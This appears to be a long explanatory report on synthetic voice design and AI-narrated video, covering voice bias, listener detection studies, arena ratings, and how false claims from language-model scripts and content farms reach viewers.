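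Describing a speaker's social status also affects the voice's gender, but the direction depends on the system. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 100 clips for each description. PromptTTS++ gave a high-status speaker a male voice every time, while the larger Parler-TTS model used female voices in 83% of high-status clips and 25% of low-status ones. Combining descriptors could also override a stereotype. PromptTTS++ almost always gave a nurse a female voice, but usually gave a "high-status", "reckless" nurse a male one. Chen and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the training recordings and partly to the text encoders, which had already learned associations between words and gender from written text.

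These studies concern occupations and status, so they don't show what the word "expert" would do, but they do show that such words can determine more about a voice than the maker intended. A maker can avoid much of the problem by naming the gender. When the gender was named, six of the seven systems Lin and colleagues tested got it right at least 88% of the time. But five of the seven produced a narrower range of voices for women than for men. Qwen3-TTS scored 16.6 for women and 28.1 for men on the variety measure.

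Naming an accent works less well. Every system could produce a North American accent fairly reliably, but at least four of the seven did worse than chance on South Asian, South African and Oceanian accents. A maker who asks for an Indian accent may get a North American one. All of these results come from open systems, and commercial products may behave differently. ElevenLabs has a setting, off by default, that uses AI to expand short descriptions. A maker who turns it on and types only "history professor" leaves even more of the choices to software.

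### Consent and training data

A designed voice has no identifiable owner to ask for permission. Hu and colleagues state that VoiceSculptor's voices do not reproduce or imitate any identifiable person, but this describes the system's purpose, and they do not report checking for accidental likenesses. A voice that starts from random noise could still happen to resemble someone, especially a speaker whose recordings helped train the model.

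Even a voice that copies nobody depends on recordings of real people. To create their character voices, Hai and colleagues recorded 12 professional actors and used more than 56,000 hours of speech from existing collections. Yang and colleagues used recordings of characters from the video game *Genshin Impact*, among other sources. Huang and colleagues used speech from films and television programmes but do not say whether the performers agreed. One of those performers would have little chance of showing that her work had shaped a particular designed voice, because the model blends what it learned from thousands of hours of speech.

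Designing a voice can also overlap with cloning one. One of ElevenLabs' two voice-design models accepts a recording along with the description and lets the user set how much each counts. If the maker of the peasant video supplied a recording of a real historian's lecture, the result could be anything from a new voice to a copy of hers, and there would be a real person to ask for consent.

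## How good is synthetic narration, and can listeners tell?

In short listening tests, the best synthetic voices score about as well as recordings of people. Listeners who try to identify the synthetic voices do better than guessing, though sometimes only slightly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from clips of a few seconds, so it applies only loosely to a ten-minute video.

### Ratings, errors and similarity

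A mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Ratings depend on the exact question and on which other clips the listeners hear, so a 4.2 in one test may be no better than a 3.9 in another. This may partly explain why VoiceSculptor did worse with a rival team's listeners than with its developers' own.

The word error rate takes no account of delivery, so a dull, monotonous reading can get a perfect score.

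Speaker similarity applies mainly to voice clones. Software calculates a speaker embedding for the original voice and another for the clone, then measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means exactly the same direction, and −1 means the opposite. A fairly high score doesn't prove that two voices sound like one person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used this measure to match each of 220 speakers with the most similar other speaker in the group. These pairs of different people had an average similarity of 0.6.

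Barrington and colleagues also asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone made with ElevenLabs, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices. The clones were therefore good but imperfect likenesses. A designed voice has no original to resemble, so the measure is useful only for checking that the narrator sounds the same from one video to the next.

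### Preference arenas and the standings in late 2026

Some testers ask listeners which of two clips is better instead of using a rating scale. A public site that ranks models from many such votes is called an arena. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely cited arena in which voters hear two models read the same text, without knowing which models they are, and must choose one. Most of the votes come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the United States or Britain. The company calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, with one model fixed at 1,000 points.

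The ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

With a lead of 60 points, the higher-rated model would win about 58.5% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.15)) ≈ 0.585), or 117 out of 200. A lead of that size can decide a ranking, but someone who heard the two models once might easily prefer the lower-rated one.

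For much of 2026 the leading models were closer than that. When a new model took the lead in June, only 24 points separated the top five, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). At that gap, the first model would beat the fifth about 53% of the time. In early August, the top two models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* were two points apart, each with a margin of error of 16 points. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 in September, and by mid-November it led with 1,341 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*.

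The table compares that rating with some of the August ones. The company recalculates its ratings several times a day, so the percentages are approximate.

| Model | Released | Rating | Expected share of votes for Eleven v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | September 2026 | 1,341 | – |
| Simba 3.2, leader in August | July 2026 | 1,229 | 66% |
| Eleven v3 | February 2026 | 1,173 | 72% |
| Google Chirp 3: HD | March 2025 | 1,051 | 84% |
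| Google WaveNet | September 2016 | 902 | 93% |

ElevenLabs reports similar results from its own blind tests. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, give an average preference of about 75% for v4 over competing models, ranging from 65% to 81%. The company chose the rivals and ran the tests, but the low of 65% is close to what the arena ratings imply for the August leader.

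In the main arena, each company's model uses its own stock voices, so some listeners may vote for a clip because they prefer the voice. Artificial Analysis therefore runs a second arena in which all the models clone the same professionally recorded voices. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS took first place in that arena with 1,177 points, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, a brief item from a Chinese financial news service. Artificial Analysis fits each arena's ratings separately, so this score can't be compared with the 1,341 in the main arena.

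Neither arena measures whether a model reads the text correctly. Artificial Analysis has a separate pronunciation test, in which at least three people check nearly every clip to see how the model handles words such as "Arkansas", abbreviations, and codes that it must read out exactly. A producer choosing a voice for a script full of dates would benefit from checking the pronunciation ranking as well as the arena rankings. The August leaderboard contained 92 models and no human narrators, so it can't show how close the best model is to a person.

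### Clones against the voices they copy

In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) played 28 British listeners six versions of a short passage from a children's story: the original human recording, three clones made by different systems, the original with most of its rise and fall in pitch removed, and a deliberately distorted recording. Listeners rated the naturalness of each from 0 to 100, with instructions to give the human recording the top score and the distorted one the bottom score.

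The ElevenLabs clone scored about as high as the human recording, and the difference was not statistically significant. The clones from two open systems, StyleTTS 2 and XTTS-v2, scored clearly lower. With 28 listeners and three speakers, the study could have missed a small gap between ElevenLabs and the human voices. The systems tested date from October 2024, and the arena ratings suggest that the best systems have improved a lot since.

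The version with flattened pitch shows how much intonation matters to listeners. Bakkouche and colleagues kept 30% of the pitch variation in a real person's reading and left the timing and loudness alone, yet listeners rated the result no more natural than the XTTS-v2 clone. This fits the common complaint that weaker synthetic voices sound flat, but it doesn't prove that flat pitch lowered the clones' scores, because Bakkouche and colleagues did not measure the clones' pitch. Listeners could presumably also rate a human narrator with a monotonous delivery no more natural than a clone.

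Clones can also be easier to understand in background noise than the people they copy. Speech researchers Adank and Wang (2026) tested ten human voices and a clone of each. Eighty people listened to 80 sentences, half human and half cloned, at four noise levels ranging from about half the power of the speech to about four times its power. The clones were up to 13.4% more intelligible, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Outperform Human Speech in Noisy Environments*.

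AIP Publishing's press release, *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), gives a higher figure of up to 20%, which Adank mentions in an interview. The abstract's figure is safer to use. According to the release, the advantage also appeared with older listeners, with American listeners, and when the speech was filtered to imitate a cochlear implant. Adank and Wang took more than 100 acoustic measurements and still don't know what causes the advantage. The clones came from ElevenLabs, according to the language-industry outlet Slator, so other systems may not share it.

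This is useful to video makers because many people watch on a phone in a noisy place, and many videos have music under the narration. Viewers with hearing loss may benefit most.

### A few seconds and ten minutes

Most test clips are very short. Voters in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* need to hear only three seconds of each clip before choosing. Barrington and colleagues used clips averaging 5.4 seconds. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used clips averaging 2.75 seconds. These came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025), which used a single sentence per voice. A ten-minute narration is more than 200 times as long as the average 2.75-second clip.

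Some faults can appear only in longer recordings. A voice may end every sentence with the same falling melody, which sounds natural at first but mechanical by the twentieth sentence. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues found that small open models also skip or invent whole passages in long scripts. A system can therefore do very well in an arena and still be tiring to listen to for ten minutes. Video makers can check for these faults by generating a few minutes of a real script instead of a sample sentence.

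Listeners also seem to recognise synthetic speech more easily in longer clips and in unscripted ones, in which the speaker answers an open question instead of reading aloud. Barrington and colleagues found higher accuracy on both, then tried to separate the two effects in a follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 new clips. The typical listener judged 77% of the unscripted clips correctly and 57% of the scripted ones, but neither effect was clear on its own, partly because the unscripted clips still tended to be longer. The length of narrated video may therefore help listeners, but it is almost always scripted, which may make synthetic speech harder to recognise. A person reading aloud produces few of the "ums" and false starts that might show she is human.

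### Telling voices apart, and leaning towards one answer

The percentage of correct answers can be misleading. Someone who answers "synthetic" every time will catch every synthetic voice without being able to hear any difference at all. Researchers therefore separate discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart, from response bias, a general tendency to give one answer. Ivory and colleagues use the standard measures of each, called d′ ("d-prime") and c:

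d′ = z(real voices called real) − z(synthetic voices called real)

c = −½ × [z(real voices called real) + z(synthetic voices called real)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A d′ of 0 means the listener can't tell the voices apart. A listener with a d′ of 1 and no bias gets 69% of answers right. A positive c means the listener leans towards answering "synthetic", and a negative c towards "real".

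In the largest of the recent studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged single clips as real or fake. They collected 35,532 judgments on real recordings and the output of 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 64.1% of the real clips and 71.2% of the fakes, so they called 28.8% of the fakes real. The z values for answering "real" are 0.36 for real clips and −0.56 for fakes, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.92 and a bias (c) of 0.10. The players could hear some difference, and they leaned slightly towards answering "synthetic".

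The table compares this result with Müller and colleagues' 2021 version of the game and with two other studies. The d′ and c values for Ivory and colleagues are the ones they reported, and the others are calculated from the average percentages.

| Study | Listeners | Right about real voices | Right about synthetic voices | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues' 2021 game | 472 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
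| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 | −0.09 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 56.5% | 51.4% | 0.20 | −0.07 |

The studies' results differ in large part because they used different synthetic voices. Müller and Choong's 138 systems include many older or weaker ones. Players caught 76.8% of the clips from flow-matching systems and 75.4% of those from designs like Tacotron 2, but only 65.9% of those from systems that predict speech tokens and 61.3% of those from commercial products. The commercial figure is the most relevant to online video, because makers can easily buy a commercial voice. It also matches the result of Barrington and colleagues, who used only ElevenLabs clones.

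Ivory and colleagues also used ElevenLabs clones, but their listeners did little better than chance. Their clips were half as long on average, contained only scripted sentences, and played only once. Those conditions probably explain some of the gap.

Practice helped a little in Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the right answer after each clip. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, and it levelled off after about 20. Age and native language made almost no difference. Self-rated experts in information technology scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else.

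Ivory and colleagues tested whether some people have a general talent for spotting AI content. Each participant judged 40 faces, half of them AI-generated, and 40 voices. They did much better with the faces, at 65.5% correct and a d′ of 0.85. Skill with faces explained only about 2% of the variation between people in skill with voices, and the link fell just short of statistical significance. Viewers who are good at spotting AI-generated thumbnails therefore have little reason to assume they can also spot synthetic narration.

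Listeners may not be able to rely on their own confidence. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their confidence at an average of 3.83 when they were right about a voice and 3.74 when they were wrong. People who relied on inflection were more likely to call a voice real but were no more accurate. People who paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, but that may not last, since makers can already add breaths to synthetic speech.

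### Marking the suspicious parts

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, reported much lower accuracy, 8.3% on fully synthetic speech, but their task was different. They gave 47 Americans 20 clips, each longer than ten seconds, and asked them to mark any parts that sounded artificial. Five clips were entirely human, five were entirely synthetic, and ten were human recordings with synthetic passages spliced in.

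The scoring divided each clip into windows of 0.2 seconds, checked each window separately, and counted any window a listener left unmarked as judged authentic. A listener who correctly decides that a ten-second synthetic clip is artificial, and places one flag where it sounds worst, scores 4% to 6%, because the flag covers two or three of the 50 windows even with the allowance for reaction time. Someone who marks nothing scores 100% on every human clip and 0% on every synthetic one.

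The 8.3% is therefore the share of synthetic speech that listeners marked, not the share of listeners who took the voices for human. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe it as below chance, but a person who places a few flags at random will also leave most of a clip unmarked. The entirely human clips are a fairer comparison, and listeners marked 3.6% of the windows in those. They marked synthetic speech more than twice as often, but they marked very little of either. The study's overall d′ was 0.43, low but above zero.

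When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the marks into one verdict per clip, all five fully synthetic clips were labelled "partially synthetic". To count as fully synthetic, a clip needed marks over more than 70% of its length. The listeners had noticed that something was wrong with these clips but had marked only parts of them. They also rated the synthetic clips as more mechanical and less expressive than the human ones, even though they left most of the synthetic speech unmarked. The pooled verdicts were right for 12 of the 20 clips, or 60%, while listeners' average confidence was 71.5%.

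In the spliced clips, listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic speech and 11.4% of the human speech around it. A change of voice partway through a clip gives listeners something to compare, which most synthetic voiceovers lack because one voice reads the entire script.

### What a verdict of "synthetic" is worth

A viewer who thinks "that's an AI voice" needs to know how likely she is to be right. This depends on her accuracy and also on how common synthetic narrators are among the videos she watches. Suppose that one narrator in five is synthetic, and that she is as accurate as Müller and Choong's players. Out of 1,000 videos:

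- 200 have synthetic narrators, and she identifies 71.2% of them, or about 142.
- 800 have human narrators, and she wrongly calls 35.9% of them synthetic, or about 287.

She calls 429 of the narrators synthetic, but only 142 of them (33%) are. When she calls a narrator human, she is right about 90% of the time, but 80% of all the narrators are human. Overall, she judges 655 of the 1,000 videos correctly. She would have judged 800 correctly by assuming that every narrator was human.

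The chance that a verdict of "synthetic" is right depends heavily on what share of narrators are synthetic. If half are, as in most of the experiments, the verdict is right 66% of the time. If four in five are, as may well be the case among anonymous history channels that post every day, it is right 89% of the time. A viewer can therefore often learn more from the kind of channel than from the voice. Most narrators on small creators' videos are still people, so a commenter's accusation based only on the sound of the voice has a good chance of being wrong.

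### Is doubt about real speech the main harm?

Müller and Choong argue that the main effect of better fakes is a loss of trust in genuine recordings. Between 2021 and 2026, listeners' accuracy on fakes fell slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They think people have become more sceptical of everything, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

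The figures only partly support this. The players in 2026 were more suspicious, but they were also worse at telling real clips from synthetic ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds synthetic. With d′ unchanged at 1.21, the fall in accuracy to 64.1% on real clips should have come with a rise to about 80% on fakes. Instead, accuracy on fakes fell slightly and d′ dropped to 0.92. This calculation uses averages over many people and systems, so the exact values are rough, but the direction is clear.

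The lean towards "synthetic" also disappears with commercial voices, which matter most here. Players mistook 38.7% of the commercial fakes for real and 35.9% of the real clips for fake, which are similar error rates. In the other two studies in the table, which used only commercial clones, listeners leaned slightly towards "real". These results don't fit well with a general collapse of trust in recorded speech.

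Some of the drop in accuracy on real speech may come from the test itself. The 2021 game used fakes from 13 older systems, and Müller and Choong do not report playing the same real recordings in both years. Listeners would doubt a noisier or odder set of real clips more, even if their attitudes had not changed. Lavan and colleagues found that people rate real voices as less real when they hear them alongside good clones, so the quality of the fakes matters too. The players had also volunteered for a game about spotting fakes. Playing the same real recordings to similar groups of people every few years would be a firmer test.

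Judging a voice to be synthetic is also different from distrusting what it says, and Müller and Choong asked listeners only for the first judgment. For a recording offered as evidence, such as a politician's phone call, the two judgments are nearly the same, because a fake recording proves nothing. But a viewer of a history video might correctly identify a synthetic voice and still believe an accurate script, or wrongly suspect a historian of using AI and ignore a good lecture. Such false suspicion harms people who narrate their own work, and the game's results are some evidence that it is common. The game measured neither this harm nor the harm from viewers believing false scripts, so it doesn't show which is greater.

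### Warned listeners and missing pictures

In all of these detection studies, participants knew that some of the voices were synthetic, and their only task was to decide which. Ivory and colleagues point out that people normally assume a voice is genuine until something makes them suspicious, and that the instructions alone give them a reason to be. Viewers who are following a story probably notice fewer synthetic voices than the experiments suggest. They may also mistake fewer human narrators for synthetic ones, since most viewers never wonder whether a voice is real. The closest to an exception is Barrington and colleagues' test of whether two clips came from the same person. They didn't tell those listeners that any voices were synthetic, but they didn't ask them to identify synthetic voices either.

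The clips also came without pictures, a title or a channel name. Barrington and colleagues cite earlier research on political speeches in which people detected fakes better from the full video than from the sound alone. Those videos showed the speaker's face, though, and a narrated history video usually doesn't show the narrator speaking. Its pictures could still make viewers more or less likely to suspect the voice. A badly generated image of a village might make a viewer wonder about the voice too, while absorbing footage might keep her from thinking about the narrator.

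## How do errors get into AI-narrated videos?

Most false statements in AI-narrated videos are already in the script when the text-to-speech program receives it. The language model that wrote the script may have invented a fact or distorted a source, or the producer may have chosen a false story to attract viewers. Pictures and titles can introduce errors even when the script is accurate, and the speech program sometimes misreads a date or a name. These errors reach the public when nobody checks the finished video.

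### What language models get wrong

How often a language model states something false depends partly on how much it knows and partly on how often it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall with hard questions on subjects such as law, health and the humanities. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gives a wrong answer to 11% of the questions that it fails to get right. Its two figures imply:

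- right − wrong = 54
- wrong = 0.11 × (100 − right)
- right ≈ 59 and wrong ≈ 5

Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but makes less than a quarter as many false statements. A model writing a script has less opportunity to decline to answer, because the producer has asked for ten minutes of text.

An ordinary script should contain a much smaller share of errors than these tests suggest, since Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. But a long script gives a model many chances to go wrong. If a script contains n checkable statements, and each has the same independent chance e of being false, then:

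chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

A 1,500-word script about medieval peasants might contain 60 factual statements. If 2% of the model's statements are false, the chance of at least one error is 70%. If 0.5% are false, the chance is still 26%.

Chatbots can also repeat false stories already in circulation. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January on ten false claims then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published by NPR in August, NPR and NewsGuard asked 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, though some of the AI summaries above search results were less dependable. The two tests used different claims, so the difference in results doesn't measure how much the chatbots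 improved.

Unlike people who test chatbots this way, a video producer may not want true answers. A request for "the remedy doctors hide from people over 60" has a false premise, so the model must either refuse or write something untrue.

### One invented study

In *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues*, written in late 2025 for McGill University's Office for Science and Society, Jonathan Jarry traced an error of this kind. The most popular video on Senior Secrets, a YouTube channel with 321,000 subscribers, had 3.3 million views. In it, a voice that Jarry thought was probably synthetic told older viewers to skip walking and do five exercises instead. The video based this advice on a "groundbreaking" 2024 study from Copenhagen.

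The video's description gave a full reference to an article in the *Scandinavian Journal of Medicine & Science in Sports*, volume 34, issue 3. Jarry found the issue, but the article wasn't in it, and a web search for the title found nothing. This kind of error is typical when a language model writes a reference from memory. The model can easily reproduce journal names and volume numbers because they follow regular patterns, but it can also make up a plausible title for a study that supports a particular claim.

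Jarry then picked four similar channels and looked up every scientific reference in their most popular videos. He could find only 5 of the 65. Some of the claims distorted real research. One video said a University of Toronto study had shown that flaxseed lowers blood pressure as well as medication does. Jarry couldn't find that study, but he found an analysis of several trials, which concluded that whole flaxseed may lower blood pressure. None of those trials had compared it with medication.

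The missing references could be honest mistakes. Jarry thinks the videos probably come from content farms in Vietnam, where people with no medical training write prompts for chatbots. Such a producer could publish 60 invented studies without knowing it. But some of the channels also had fictitious doctors as hosts, which can't have been accidental. Jarry sent five channels a list of their fake citations, and none responded. A producer who read that list and left the videos up could no longer call the citations an honest mistake. YouTube later removed Senior Secrets, according to an update to Jarry's article, *How AI videos are deceiving Canadians with medical misinformation*.

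### Summaries, pictures and titles

A model can also make mistakes when it has the right source. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers AI assistants gave to news questions in 2025. They found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers and serious sourcing problems in about a third. These assistants are now out of date, and they were already improving. According to the EBU and BBC report, 37% of answers about BBC journalism had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier study.

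In November 2025, Amazon introduced Video Recaps on Prime Video to remind viewers of a show's previous season. The software identified the main plot points, chose matching clips, and added an AI-generated voiceover. Viewers soon found mistakes in the recap of *Fallout*, a drama set after a nuclear war. Thurrott reported that the narration placed the show's flashbacks in the 1950s, although they take place in 2077, and misdescribed a choice that one of the main characters faces in the final episode.

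*Fallout*'s flashbacks imitate the look of 1950s America, so software that relied on the pictures could easily get the date wrong. Anyone who knew the show would probably have caught the mistake. The recaps had disappeared from all five shows in the trial by the time Engadget published *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout* in December. The mistake was almost certainly honest, because Amazon had the episodes, wanted viewers to watch the next season, and had nothing to gain from a false summary.

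A video can combine misleading pictures with accurate narration, or genuine pictures with a false story. One network of channels used AI-generated footage to illustrate the real capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* describes channels that combined invented court cases and AI narration with real footage from courtrooms and police body cameras. Viewers could correctly recognise that footage as real and still not know whether the case had happened.

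### False news at scale

The Maduro footage came from a network of 26 English and Russian channels that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab investigated in March 2026. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes how the channels mixed real news with invented events. On 2 January, for example, the channel Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Other videos reported strikes on military sites in Rzeszów, Poland, for which there was no credible evidence. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, using the same neutral tone for invented events as for real ones.

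The 26 channels had more than 1.8 billion views between them, but some of those views may belong to earlier, unrelated videos. The total covers each channel's whole lifetime, and DFRLab suspects that some of the older channels, the oldest of which dates from 2007, became content farms only in 2025. A single channel accounts for more than a billion of the views. Such changes of use are common enough to be the subject of a study, *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025). A channel that built its audience on cat memes can switch to election news and keep its subscribers.

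At least one channel in the network had also published video descriptions that still included a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. Whoever uploaded those videos probably hadn't read the descriptions, let alone checked the scripts. The leftover text is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show whether a person asked for the Mykolaiv story or a model made it up.

Neylan and colleagues traced a network of at least 29 accounts but couldn't establish whether its operators wanted money or influence. They raise the possibility that the operators were building an audience for later propaganda. Five of the channels opened on the same day in June 2025 and posted their first videos almost simultaneously two days later. Every channel in one group had at least two videos about tension between the Philippines and Malaysia, including alleged clashes between warships that both navies denied.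 A viewer who looked for a second source on YouTube could have found the same story on another of these channels. Neylan and colleagues used the videos' titles to sort them by topic and didn't count how many of the 7,300 contained false claims.

The motive was clearer in Britain. Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK* (2025) summarises an investigation by the non-profit Reset Tech, which linked most of more than 150 YouTube channels hostile to the Labour Party to people seeking advertising income, not to foreign governments. The channels published over 56,000 videos and received nearly 1.2 billion views in 2025. Many of the videos included invented stories about the prime minister, Keir Starmer, such as arrests and public humiliations. YouTube removed all the channels after Reset Tech contacted it. The scripts were AI-generated, but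 some of the voices may have been human, since Digital Watch mentions "British-accented narration" and The Guardian (2025) mentions British narrators.

An invented arrest is harder to explain as an honest mistake than a wrong date, because a producer can check in seconds whether the arrest happened and has an obvious reason not to. Still, a false claim alone is rarely enough to tell whether the producer made an honest mistake. Better evidence comes from what producers say about their methods, how they respond to corrections, and whether a video's title contradicts its script.

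### Why false videos pay

False and unchecked videos can be profitable because they cost so little to make. If a channel earns $2 per thousand views, an assumed figure, a video that costs $10 to produce breaks even at 5,000 views. Ten hours of fact-checking at $30 an hour would raise the cost to $310 and the break-even point to 155,000 views. The channels in the Reset Tech investigation averaged about 21,000 views per video. At the assumed rate, an average video would earn a little over $40, which is about four times the cost of the unchecked version but far less than the cost of the checked one.

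A few channels earn far more. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) reported on a survey by the video-editing company Kapwing of the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country. The survey found 278 channels that published only low-quality AI content, and estimated that together they made about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each. However, these are some of the most successful channels in the world.

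Synthetic narration encourages errors mainly by making it easier to publish more videos. *Social media accounts use AI-generated audio to push 2024 election misinformation* (Swann, 2024) cites a University of British Columbia study which found that text-to-speech led TikTok creators to make more videos. The researchers, Xiaoke Zhang and Mi Zhou, told Swann that the technology also helps people hide who they are, which may make them feel less responsible for accuracy. Swann's main example was a TikTok video from February 2024 in which an apparently synthetic narrator falsely announced that Donald Trump had pulled out of the presidential race. It had over 161,000 views before TikTok removed it.

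Producers can also use cheap videos to find out what recommendation systems will promote. Several of the channels in the DFRLab investigation switched together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran, which is consistent with testing topics for engagement. Political anger seems to attract engagement. Aengus Bridgman, director of McGill's Media Ecosystem Observatory, said that polarising subjects such as Alberta's independence are lucrative for makers of AI content, according to The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026).

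YouTube has tried to weaken these incentives. In July 2025 it tightened its rules to stop channels from earning money from videos it considers mass-produced or repetitive, according to Global News' *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content*. The rule doesn't prohibit AI narration or depend on whether a video is true, so a channel could comply with it while publishing one carefully produced falsehood a week. An accurate channel might break the rule by using the same template every day.

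YouTube's rules on advertising income are separate from the rules against spam and deception that it uses for removals. Removals can be temporary. YouTube told the Canadian Press in October 2025 that it had terminated both channels of The Canadian Reporter, but one was back later that month. YouTube says that people upload 500 hours of video every minute and that it relies partly on users to report violations. It doesn't publish enough about individual channels for outsiders to tell which ones are being paid. DFRLab saw advertisements on the war videos but couldn't confirm that the channels received any of the money.

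### Human presenters with the same scripts

Several networks have hired people to read their scripts, and their videos were still full of errors, which suggests that synthetic voices are not the source of the problem. The practice is older than today's AI tools. In 2020, DFRLab and the technology site CNET investigated a group of YouTube channels and found that many had hired voice actors to read text copied from fringe political websites.

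DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes channels that reached more than five million views before YouTube suspended most of them that summer. In August, similar channels appeared with real people on screen. The Canadian Press used reverse image searches to identify five of these presenters as actors or voice artists for hire. One of their scripts referred to "Trudeau's government" about five months after Justin Trudeau had resigned. It also described a news conference by Alberta's premier on a day when she was on holiday, and the province's official channel has no recording of the event.

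*Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada. The researchers transcribed 4,474 videos with nearly 40 million views in total. Five of the channels used human narrators, and the others used synthetic voices or AI avatars. In the most popular video on The Canadian Reporter, a channel fronted by a voice actor from Pennsylvania, the narrator said that 65% of Albertans, 61% of people in Saskatchewan and 58% of Manitobans openly supported separation or joining the United States. No published poll contains those numbers. In other videos, one narrator read the stage direction "cough" aloud, and another called the Alberta Prosperity Project the "Atlanta prosperity project".

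Ross and colleagues suspect that the channels hired people in response to YouTube's July 2025 rule change. They also compared the network with six channels run by genuine Albertan separatists. The network's videos favoured joining the United States in 7% of their one-minute segments, compared with 0.6% for the real separatists. A language model classified the segments, and the researchers spot-checked the results. The comparison measures political slant rather than accuracy, but it suggests that viewers were getting a distorted picture of what Albertan separatists want.

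The best-documented case is Virelox, an American company that Tani investigated for Semafor in September 2026. Its founder, Caleb Chan, had previously run a stock-picking channel. Virelox hired presenters through freelance and casting sites. One advertisement offered $26 per video, far more than synthetic narration costs but far less than a voice-acting agency would charge. The presenters supplied their own cameras and had 24 hours to deliver each recording.

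The presenters appeared as independent commentators named "William", "Omar" and "Victoria Foster". Their scripts seemed to be at least partly AI-generated. Seven accounts used the sentence "here's the part that should stop you cold", and several videos opened with the birth of a politician. Frank George, the actor who played William, told Semafor that he worked through a broker and didn't know who was paying him. Another presenter denounced Trump on one channel, then reappeared on a pro-Trump channel a few weeks after the first stopped posting.

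Many of the network's worst errors were in its titles. One title suggested that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures, but the video contained no such claim and argued the opposite. According to another title, the state's governor was refusing to approve a tax that she in fact supported. When a script is right and its title is wrong, a producer chasing clicks is a better explanation than a model lacking the facts, although software may well have written the titles too. Chan had also posted his conclusion from experiments with YouTube's algorithm: "manufacturing news > reporting news."

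The scripts were more accurate than the titles. The research company Riddance AI analysed 622 transcripts and found that most of the underlying claims followed real reporting, according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. But one video reported an ultimatum from the investment firm Citadel that the company never issued. The network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments, and Riddance AI thinks most of the commenters were real people.

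Chan told Semafor that Virelox employed more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts and used no AI-generated presenters. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026) reports that YouTube then terminated 20 channels for breaking its spam rules. Chan confirmed the details of the original story but called it a "hit piece" and described his videos as exposés of hypocritical socialists.

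These presenters had little time or pay and often knew little about the subject, so they were unlikely to catch mistakes, and a human voice therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the script.

### How common are errors overall?

Nobody appears to have measured the error rate of AI-narrated videos in general. The investigations below all began with channels that already looked suspicious, so their findings can't be used to estimate it.

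| Investigation | Channels | Videos | Views | Narrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab, March 2026 | 26 | no total | over 1.8 billion, lifetime | mostly synthetic |
| Reset Tech, in Digital Watch | over 150 | over 56,000 | nearly 1.2 billion in 2025 | British-accented, possibly mixed |
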